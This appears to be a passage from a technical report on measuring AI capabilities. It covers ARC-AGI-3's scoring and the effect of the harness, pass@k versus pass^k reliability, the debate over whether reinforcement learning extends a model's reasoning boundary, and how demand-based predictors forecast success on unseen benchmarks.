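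Evaluators can also count penalized mistakes. DiG-bench is a set of text games with hidden rules and a limited number of lives. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark's 21 public games at medium reasoning effort. The model lost 96 lives in a basic harness and 34 in the paper's own harness, which has the model write its theory of each game as a program.

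Chollet's first benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, holds experience almost constant and measures skill. Each puzzle shows about three examples of a coloured grid before and after a transformation, and the test-taker has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. The score is the share of puzzles solved. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, instead fixes the required skill, which is finishing a level, and bases the score on how much interaction the player needs to do so.

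### The games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. In one public game, the player has to carry a symbol to a target, changing it on the way so that it matches, before running out of energy. Some of the refuelling stations work only once, which the player has to find out by trying.

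The games in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) require only the basic knowledge that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist and can block one another. They contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. After the first level, random play should win less than once in 10,000 tries.

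The Foundation's designers checked that the games differ by asking whether one program that plays two of them could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together. If so, the games were probably too similar. This test applies the idea behind Chollet's formula to programs that people can actually write.

The Foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter. The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

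The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among only the people who finished it, or the third lowest number if four or five people did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored about 48% on the public games. A score of 100% is therefore well above average human performance.

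### How the scoring works

The score for a completed level is the square of a ratio:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)²

A level the agent doesn't finish scores zero. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. The benchmark score is the unweighted average across games.

Take a simplified game with three levels:

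| Level | Weight | Human actions | Agent actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 0 |

The weights add up to 6, so the agent scores 2.25 / 6, or 37.5%. It loses half of the available marks because it fails the last level.

Two caps limit the reward for beating the human baseline. The first limits the score on a single level to 115%, according to the Foundation's explanation, although its printed formula squares the 1.15 and would allow about 132%. The second limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed, which is 3/6 here. If the agent had finished both of its levels in very few actions, it would have scored 50% instead of the 57.5% that the 115% cap alone would allow.

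The caps stop one lucky shortcut from dominating the result, but they also make an overall score of 100% less informative, because agents that differ in efficiency can get it. In a game with five levels, an agent could take twice as many actions as the human on level 1, match the human on levels 2 to 4, score 115% on level 5 and get 100% overall. An agent that took half as many actions as the human on every level would also get 100%.

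### From under 1% to 100%

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026. When the benchmark was released in March, the best score was 0.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's software. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that this score also came from an adapted set-up. Mowshowitz reported the November results on the standard set-up.

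| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

GPT-6 Astra had already used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. OpenAI's next model could therefore gain only 0.1 points on the adapted set-up, and the benchmark can no longer show progress there.

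### What the gap between set-ups implies

The set-ups differ mainly in memory. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward the notes it selects. The adapted one also preserves the model's private reasoning from turn to turn and condenses old material when the conversation grows too long.

OpenAI investigated the effect of the official software in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The software discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A frame written out as text takes about 4,000 characters, so the model could see roughly the last 40 frames at most. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced one-sixth as much output.

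The 30-point gap for GPT-6.2 Astra mostly reflects a difference in what the model could remember, since the same model played the same kind of game in both set-ups. Learning requires both working something out and retaining it. Human testers keep their memories between moves, so the adapted set-up is closer to the conditions of the human test. It also gives a better idea of how quickly the model learns in normal use.

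Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about nine points on the standard set-up, but this isn't a fair ranking of the companies because it doesn't show which model would learn faster with its memory intact. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use but rules out software made for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He acknowledges a possible "parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considers it acceptable if they report the settings and costs.

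Such scores can easily mislead when they come from different sets of games. That headline compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. Sol's score comes from the public games, which are easier, while Opus 5's appears to come from the hidden ones. On the public games, Opus 5 scored 40.7% with the official software, slightly more than Sol did with OpenAI's improvements.

In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of memory from those of other changes by improving GPT-5.6 Sol's harness one step at a time and recording the model's score on the 25 public games.

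| Change, added to all those above it | Score |
|---|---|
| Official software, with frames as text | 13.3% |
| Frames as pictures | 47.3% |
| More time and more actions allowed | 51.7% |
| One continuous conversation, with summaries of old material | 65.8% |
| Two files for notes, and advice on using them | 70.1% |
| A store of all past frames that the model can inspect | 94.1% |
| Exact colour values for chosen cells | 99.0% |

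The largest single gain came from showing the model frames as pictures instead of text. The Foundation had concluded from earlier tests that perception was not what held models back, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when researchers gave it a specialised harness that still used the official interface. Both results can be right, because pictures may have helped mainly by leaving more room in the model's context window for earlier steps. A picture takes up about one-thirteenth as much of that space as a text frame, and when Han and colleagues put text frames back into their finished harness, the model did almost as well as with pictures.

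### Thinking costs nothing

ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves that affect the game, so a model can reason for an hour before each move, write programs and simulate thousands of positions without lowering its score.

The set-up can have a large effect on scores. On the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. On the adapted set-up it scored 98% or more at both, so extra thinking seems to have made up for poor memory on the standard one. The standard run also cost less at maximum effort, about $26,000 instead of $48,000, because the model finished the games in fewer moves.

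Zeng and colleagues' harness shows how a system can replace moves with computation. The agent writes a program that predicts what each action will do, checks it against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to search for a plan. The agent took 65 actions on one level with the planning tools and 233 without them. Both versions had a program that correctly predicted every earlier recorded move, so the difference came from planning, not knowledge of the rules.

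The Foundation defends counting only actions on the grounds that a system that takes fewer actions has needed less data and taken fewer risks, and that action counts allow a direct comparison with people. This is reasonable for a robot or a laboratory, where a wrong move can break something and thinking takes comparatively few resources. It is less reasonable for measuring what learning costs. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game if that covers one pass through the 55 games in the test set. Human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or about $20 per game. Chollet's 2019 paper lists computation, time and energy as alternative kinds of efficiency but leaves them out of the formula, and the leaderboard reports cost separately.

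### The effect of squaring

Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for small inefficiencies. An agent that takes 10% more actions than the human baseline scores 83% on that level, one that takes 50% more scores 44%, and one that takes twice as many scores 25%. The Foundation chose this rule because it considered a plain ratio too generous, since an agent that took twice as many actions would score 50%.

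Squaring the ratio of human actions to agent actions can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent finishes every level of every game but always takes 50% more actions than the human. Another matches the human on half of the games and finishes no levels in the rest. With squaring, the first agent scores 44% and the second 50%. With a plain ratio, the first scores 67% and the second still scores 50%. Many people would call the first agent more adaptable.

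A low score can therefore mean that a system fails to learn or that it learns a little slowly. Squaring also exaggerates late progress. An agent that goes from three times the human number of actions to the same number raises its score from 11% to 100% without completing any more levels.

To save money, the official test stops an agent once it has used five times the median number of actions humans took on a level. By then the agent could earn at most about 4% for that level, so the Foundation considers the loss negligible. But an agent stopped there also misses the later levels, which carry more weight. In an experiment by Han and colleagues, relaxing the limits on actions and time added about four points.

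### Training on similar games

The most serious threat to the measure is practice before the test. A system that has trained on a million similar games may need very few moves in a new one because it has already learned what to look for. It would score high, but Chollet's formula would treat it like System B in the earlier example. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure priors, so it has to rely on the games being new.

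Scores on earlier versions of the benchmark may partly reflect training on similar puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on that benchmark's public puzzles. The rules allowed this because those puzzles were meant to teach the format. But a developer can go much further by having a model invent and solve new puzzles, checking the answers automatically, and training the model on the successful reasoning. The Foundation believes that frontier models have trained on similar puzzles densely enough that they need to adapt less during the test, whether or not their developers intended this.

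A test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2 gave strong evidence that ARC material was in the model's training data. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with instructions that mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. Yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC puzzles use for those numbers. The test doesn't show how much this exposure raised the score, because a model could know the colour code and still have to work out each puzzle.

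Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARC Prize 2025* that AI systems reason well only in areas their training covers, whereas human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in the same way. If so, a high score on a new set of puzzles may show that the system's training covered that kind of puzzle, not that the system can adapt to anything. The 2019 paper advised against using such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes. That would exclude every large language model, since all of them have learned far more than the basic ideas about objects and space that the games assume.

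The Foundation responded by keeping most of the games secret and making them unlike the public ones. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, which are harder and mostly use different mechanics, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models over the internet, which carries some risk of leaks, and the other half are for a competition in which systems run offline.

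A system can score well on the public games without being able to learn new ones. The Foundation released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. The specialised harness that raised Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one public game left it at 0% on another. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) got about 99% with GPT-5.6 Sol but concludes only that the public set is saturated, because the model is newer than the games. The 99% that Han and colleagues obtained calls for the same caution, but their comparison of harnesses is still informative because every step used the same model and games.

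Keeping the games private protects against memorised solutions, but a developer can still build thousands of games in the same style to prepare its system. The Foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to keep such systems off its official leaderboard. Although it can refuse a custom harness, it can't inspect the training data of a closed model.

The offline competition permits such preparation, and its results suggest that the private games are within reach of smaller systems. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using an open model on a single graphics card. The entry had no training on the test games, and during play it learned only by recording confirmed rules and rejected guesses in its own files.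 But one selected version used weights from further reinforcement learning, so its score combines learning before the test with learning during it.

The timing of the official scores doesn't show how much practice contributed to them. Zeng and colleagues observe that, with the basic software, no model whose training data ended before the games' release has scored above 30%. The models that scored higher could have learned from material about the benchmark, but they are also newer and better at most other things, which could also explain their scores.

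Tests in a different format help a little. On DiG-bench, whose games consist of short strings of text, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games at maximum effort with basic software, and all 21 with Zeng and colleagues' harness. Practice on coloured grids alone probably wouldn't produce that result, but developers may also have trained the model on other games with hidden rules.

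## Is the limit what a system can do once or what it does reliably?

A capability boundary depends on how often a system has to succeed. Researchers who want to know whether a system can do a task at all use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For work that has to go right every time, the more useful figure is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced under the name pass^k. If the chance of success on each attempt is p and the attempts are independent:

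at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

all successes = p^k

A system with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, while one with a 90% chance per attempt has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

The right choice depends mainly on whether something can check the results. A programmer with good tests can run a system a hundred times and keep the one program that passes. An airline can't let a system rebook a passenger eight times and keep the best booking, so every failure counts.

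Evaluators estimate both figures from a limited number of attempts. Suppose a system succeeds on 4 of 8 attempts. The eight attempts form 28 pairs, and 6 of these contain only successes, so the estimated chance of two successes in a row is 6/28, or 21%. Squaring the success rate would give 25%, which is too high on average because overestimating the rate raises its square more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

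The two measures can rank systems differently. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, gave a Gemini model and an Opus model eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. Gemini succeeded at least once on 19 tasks and Opus on 17, but Opus completed six tasks on all eight attempts and Gemini completed none that consistently. Gemini's two-task lead could easily be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the six-task gap in consistency, which also matters more to a bank.

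### Repeated attempts at the same task

The formulas above apply to one task at a time, using the system's chance of success on that task. They can be badly wrong when applied to a benchmark average. In this example, two systems have the same average:

| | Average success | At least one success in 8 | All 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System L always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
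| System M has an even chance on every task | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Retrying greatly helps a system that has an even chance of solving every task, but it doesn't help one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Real systems are somewhere in between. METR found that GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, and the rest were split evenly between tasks it always solved and tasks it never solved. If it had an even chance on each task in the mixed third, it would succeed at least once in six attempts on 66% of the tasks and all six times on 34%. With an even chance on every task, those figures would be 98% and 2%.

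Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern in METR's wider data, where 83% of results were unanimous, against about 60% expected from the system and the task's length alone. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and each system has strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks, so results can agree this often without one run influencing the next. But someone who doesn't know a system's chance of success on a given task should expect another failure to be more likely after seeing one, so retries achieve less than the average score suggests.

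Coding agents are similarly uneven. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores fell by a factor of two to three when all three attempts had to succeed instead of at least one. If every task were equally hard, a system that solved half of them at least once in three attempts would have a 21% chance of success per attempt, and would solve less than 1% of them on all three. The actual drop was much smaller, which means that systems solved some tasks fairly consistently and others hardly ever. In one category of *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, 11 of 13 agents solved no task correctly on all three attempts.

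### Lucky answers

Pass@k also rewards guessing. On a question with four options, a random guesser has a 25% chance of being right in one attempt, a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight, and a 99% chance in 16. The chance of guessing right eight times in a row is one in 65,536, so requiring every attempt to succeed almost eliminates the problem.

Questions without answer options are harder to get right by guessing, but it can still happen. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who picked one at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once. A program that has to pass a full set of tests is much harder to produce by luck.

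### Does reinforcement learning extend the boundary?

Guessing matters in a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method for training reasoning models. The model attempts many problems, software marks its final answers right or wrong, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The trained model usually does better on a single attempt, but researchers disagree about whether it can also solve problems that the base model couldn't, which would extend its "reasoning boundary".

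*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given a single attempt at each, but the base models solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

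For example, suppose a base model solves four problems on half of its attempts and six others on 2% of its attempts. Its average success rate is 21%, but with 256 attempts at each problem it would solve nearly all ten. If training raises its success rate to 90% on seven problems and lowers it to zero on the other three, the average rises to 63%, but the share solved with 256 attempts falls to 70%.

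One reply is that base models often reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was right and a second language model judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model outperformed the base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier problem sets, which the base model could solve within a few attempts, and it had no advantage on Minerva.

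Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked some solutions by hand. They could clearly judge the solutions to six AIME 2024 problems that the base model rarely solved, and five of those problems had at least one sound solution. Six problems are too few to settle the question. Wen and colleagues checked many more solutions, but they used a small model as the judge, and it sometimes gave inconsistent verdicts. They therefore ran it several times on each solution and compared three ways of combining the verdicts.

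Other researchers argue that the training was too short. In 2025, the ProRL project reported that prolonged training expanded the set of problems that models could solve. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, 2026) tested the idea with a small model that they trained from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. The model learned rules for replacing strings of letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce a long string to a single letter, using at most 256 tokens.

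The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step, but these became more common than single steps only after about 12,500 rounds of training. A shorter experiment would have missed much of the gain. Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, to simplify logic circuits.

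A falling pass@k score can also hide new abilities. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that developers typically sample about eight attempts per problem during training. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated chance of success per attempt is 12.5%, which already makes at least one success in 256 attempts almost certain. More training on that problem can't noticeably improve its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it fails other problems it could solve before. In their experiment, extending training from five passes through the data to twenty raised the average single-attempt score on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

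During this training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. The overall decline that Yue and colleagues observed is therefore weak evidence that the models learned nothing new.

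The kind of task seems to matter too. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) first trained a simple image classifier mostly on a few common digits. Reinforcement learning on the rare digits then widened the range of images it could recognise, until it began to forget the common digits. They suggest that reinforcement learning likewise widens the range of problems language models can solve in unfamiliar areas, where they have little to forget, but can narrow it in mathematics and programming, where the base model is already strong.

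Results for programming are mixed. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model trained to write solutions to competition problems kept its lead over the starting model at 256 attempts, but a model trained to verify solutions had almost lost its lead.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* reports that reinforcement learning expands what search agents can solve on questions where the second search depends on the result of the first. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the trained agent solved 81 and the base agent 77. The trained agent gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. On mathematics problems, which weren't part of the training, it gained three and lost three. The comparison with imitation is stronger evidence. An agent trained to copy expert solutions to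 the same training questions solved only 73. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitation-trained agent couldn't, and failed on only one that the other solved.

The broadest recent comparison favours the sceptics. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from, and divided each gain into three parts:

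- Finishing is the gain from answering before the token limit.
- Reliability is the gain from being right more often once finished.
- Reach is the gain from solving problems that the starting model finished and got wrong eight times out of eight, minus the equivalent losses.

Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also examined 121 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. With 56 more attempts, the starting model solved 87 of them. For 31 of the other 34, the difference between the models disappeared when Yang generated the answers again or was only in the form of the answer. The remaining three showed a real difference in the physics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a similar result for 29 school maths problems that a model got right only after training. The base model solved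 all 29 within 64 attempts.

On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable at familiar kinds of mathematics and physics. It can also produce new solutions when a task rewards a procedure that the base model almost never puts together on its own. Most of these experiments used open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence about the much larger training runs behind the leading systems.

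### A boundary set by accuracy

Chen and colleagues define a "reasoning boundary" as a threshold of accuracy. They call tasks completely feasible if accuracy is above 90%, completely infeasible if it is below 10%, and partially feasible in between. When GPT-3.5-Turbo planned solutions to maths problems, plans with fewer than two steps were completely feasible and plans with more than four were completely infeasible.

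A system with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 independent attempts. A task just below the 10% line can therefore be "completely infeasible" in this framework yet well inside the boundary that Yue and colleagues measured. Chen and colleagues also tried taking the model's most common answer over many attempts, which improved accuracy on partially feasible tasks but not on completely infeasible ones. Without a way to check answers, this method can easily select a common mistake over a correct answer that appears once in ten attempts.

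The framework also predicts the limit for a task that needs two skills, such as calculation and planning:

combined limit = 1 / (N₁ / (B₁ − b₁) + N₂ / (B₂ − b₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the limits for the separate skills, and the other symbols are constants that depend on the task. The combined limit is a weighted harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the weaker skill. Suppose both Ns are 1 and both bs are 0, with a limit of 12 for calculation and 4 for planning. The combined limit is then 1 / (1/12 + 1/4), or 3. Doubling the calculation limit raises it only to about 3.4, and even perfect calculation would raise it only to 4, while doubling the planning limit raises it to 4.8.

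The predicted lines matched the results for arithmetic, maths word problems and questions that require several facts. But the adjustable constants make a good match easier to achieve, and most of the experiments used GPT-3.5-Turbo. *RBF++* extends the law to skills that researchers can't measure directly by assuming that those skills have constant limits.

### Budgets, harnesses and effort settings

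Any of these limits can change even if the model doesn't. The simplest cause is the token budget, because a model that runs out of tokens before answering scores zero. In Yang's comparison, whether models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the change in scores at budgets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. On one group of problems where the trained models had done better with 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and their starting models scored 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%.

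A tight token limit can also make training look harmful. One model learned to write longer answers, so the share it finished within 2,000 tokens fell from 98% to 65%. Yang therefore recommends comparing models at or above the token limit used in training. The limit also matters in the letter-replacement experiment, where the harder problems were hard because the step-by-step solution didn't fit into 256 tokens. The base model might have solved some of them with a higher limit.

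For agents, the limit also depends on how many interactions each attempt allows. An agent that has to find the nationality of a film's director must first search for the director's name, then for the nationality. If the harness allows only one search per attempt, the agent will fail even in a thousand attempts unless the model knows or guesses the answer. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* therefore states the limit for a given number of attempts and rounds of interaction.

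Many models also have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before acting. This setting made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3's standard set-up. Even a smaller change can greatly alter a time horizon. Suppose a better harness or a higher effort setting raises a system's success rate on two-hour tasks from 50% to 65%. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, the 50% horizon rises from two hours to about four. METR guards against one such effect by checking after its runs whether the model had enough tokens.

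### What a failed test shows

A genuine success proves that a system can do a task under at least one set of conditions, but failures put no firm upper limit on its ability. More attempts narrow the uncertainty. After eight failures in eight attempts, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 31%, at the 95% confidence level. That upper bound falls to 4.6% after 64 failures in a row and 0.3% after 1,024. These bounds apply only to the configuration tested, so even a thousand failures with a poor harness provide little evidence about how the system would perform with a good one.

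Allowing infinitely many attempts would make the boundary of what a system can do meaningless. Yue and colleagues note that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. A claim that a system "can" do something therefore needs to be based on a realistic number of attempts.

Reliability is hard to establish from a few runs. Six successes in six attempts are compatible with a success rate of only 61%. To show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time on a task, an evaluator would need about 300 consecutive successes.

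The number of attempts and successes for each task is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can then calculate the average success rate, the chance of at least one success and the chance of repeated success. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) comes close to what readers need, with 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Readers also need the model version, harness, effort setting, and limits on tokens, time and interactions. Evaluators should count unfinished attempts separately from wrong answers, and check the reasoning where a lucky guess is plausible.

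*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends that comparisons of a model before and after training list the problems that only the base model solved, since a higher average can hide these losses. Evaluations should also state how they count technical faults. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts errors in the test software and in the connection to the model as failures, which is reasonable for a company buying a complete service but understates what the model itself can do.

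## Do these measures predict results on unfamiliar tasks?

A measure can forecast whether a system will succeed at a new task only if people can place the task on the measure's scale before any system has tried it. With a time horizon, they estimate how long the task would take a person, and with a demand profile, they rate the task's demands. Lexin Zhou and colleagues point out that a basic item response model can't make such a forecast, because it estimates a question's difficulty from systems' previous answers. The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same limitation, because it can't assign a difficulty to a new benchmark until some systems have taken it.

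### What researchers hide

Researchers test a measure's forecasts by fitting it to some results and using it to predict others they set aside. The table lists the usual designs, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| What researchers hide | What a good forecast shows | How information can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions | The measure works for more questions of the same kind | Near-copies of a hidden question stay in the fitting data |
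| Whole task families | It works for a new kind of task from a familiar source | Tasks in one benchmark share authors, format and marking |
| Whole benchmarks | It works for tasks that other people designed | Benchmarks borrow questions from one another and overlap in subject |
| Whole domains, such as chemistry | It works in a new field | Analysts may have chosen the scales after seeing results in that field |
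| All systems released after a set date | It works for future systems | Developers may train new systems on the test questions, or analysts may revise the measure |

The last design changes the systems instead of the tasks, so researchers can combine it with any of the others. The hardest test is forecasting how a future system will do in a new field.

Nguyen and Fithian guarded against such leaks by keeping task families together. Zhu held out only one economic benchmark at a time, so leaks were still possible.

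### Discrimination and calibration

A forecast can be good or bad in two separate ways. One is discrimination, or how well a predictor separates the tasks a system will complete from those it will fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

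Calibration is how well predicted probabilities match actual success rates. If a well-calibrated predictor gives a system an 80% chance of completing each task in a large set, the system will complete about 80% of them. Researchers measure calibration by grouping similar predictions and finding the gap between each group's average prediction and its success rate. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the calibration error.

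The predictor in this example ranks ten tasks well but is badly overconfident:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance | 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% | 95% | 94% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% |
| Result | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Pairing each of the five passes with each of the five failures gives 25 pairs. The pass has the higher prediction in every pair except tasks 5 and 6, so the AUROC is 24/25, or 0.96. But the average prediction is about 91%, and the system completed only half of the tasks. For tasks 1 to 5, the average prediction was 97% and the success rate was 80%, a gap of 17 points. For tasks 6 to 10, the average prediction was about 85% and the success rate was 20%, a gap of 65 points. Averaging these gaps gives a calibration error of 41 points. A manager who handed over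 all seven tasks with a predicted chance of success of at least 90% would expect about 0.3 failures but get two.

Lowering all the predictions would improve the calibration without changing the ranking. But the manager needs results from similar tasks to know how far to lower them, and unfamiliar tasks have no such results. A predictor that gave every task a 50% chance would have the opposite problem, with perfect calibration here but an AUROC of 0.5.

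A predictor can also get a high AUROC just by identifying which benchmark each question comes from. Suppose a system passes 90 of the 100 questions in one benchmark and 30 of the 100 in another. A predictor that gives every question in the first benchmark a 90% chance of success, and every question in the second a 30% chance, has an AUROC of 0.81 and perfect calibration. But it contains no information about what makes one question harder than another, and it would be useless on a third benchmark.

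### Demand ratings against two rivals

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues compared three ways of predicting whether a system would answer a question correctly. They used the 15 systems and 16,108 questions from which they had drawn up their ability profiles, and trained a separate predictor of each kind for every system:

- The demand-based predictor used only the question's 19 ratings. It was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.
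- The embedding-based predictor was also a random forest, but it used the average of the question's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent how people use each word.
- The fine-tuned predictor was Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that they trained to predict success from the text of the question.

The easiest test split the questions into ten groups and predicted each group from the other nine. The second test held out whole tasks, and the third held out whole benchmarks. The table gives the average AUROC, with the calibration error in percentage points in brackets. More accurate systems count for more in the averages.

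| Predictor | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.75 (3.7) |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | 0.48 (11.4) |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 (4.3) | 0.79 (7.5) | 0.69 (12.1) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model ranked questions as well as the demand ratings did, but its calibration was worse. It also took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each system, while the demand-based forest took four seconds on a laptop chip, not counting the time GPT-4o took to rate the questions.

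The demand ratings had a clear lead on unseen benchmarks, but their AUROC of 0.75 means they still ranked a failure above a success in about a quarter of success-failure pairs. The embeddings did no better than chance overall, and for GPT-4o their AUROC was 0.40, so they tended to rank questions in the wrong order. Hiding whole benchmarks may have caused this. When researchers hide a benchmark that is hard for GPT-4o, the remaining questions are easier on average, so a predictor with little other information will overestimate GPT-4o's success on the hidden questions, and it will underestimate it when the hidden benchmark is easy. Combining the results then ranks questions from hard benchmarks above those from easy ones.

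The demand ratings also transferred better for some systems than for others. Their AUROC for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on unseen benchmarks, but for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the data. Few questions were hard enough for the strongest systems to fail, and some benchmarks combined demands in ways the others did not. They expect a broader set of questions to bring results on unseen benchmarks up to the level for familiar tasks, but they haven't tested this.

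GPT-4o produced the ratings, and it is much better at interpreting text than an 8-billion-parameter model, so the ratings' advantage may come partly from GPT-4o instead of the choice of scales. But GPT-4o's separate ratings of the demands predicted success much better than its single rating of difficulty did, so separating the demands evidently helped.

None of these tests excluded a whole domain from the predictors' training data. For example, when Zhou and colleagues set aside the science questions in SciBench, the predictors could still learn from the science questions in MMLU-Pro.

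### Predictability as a property of systems

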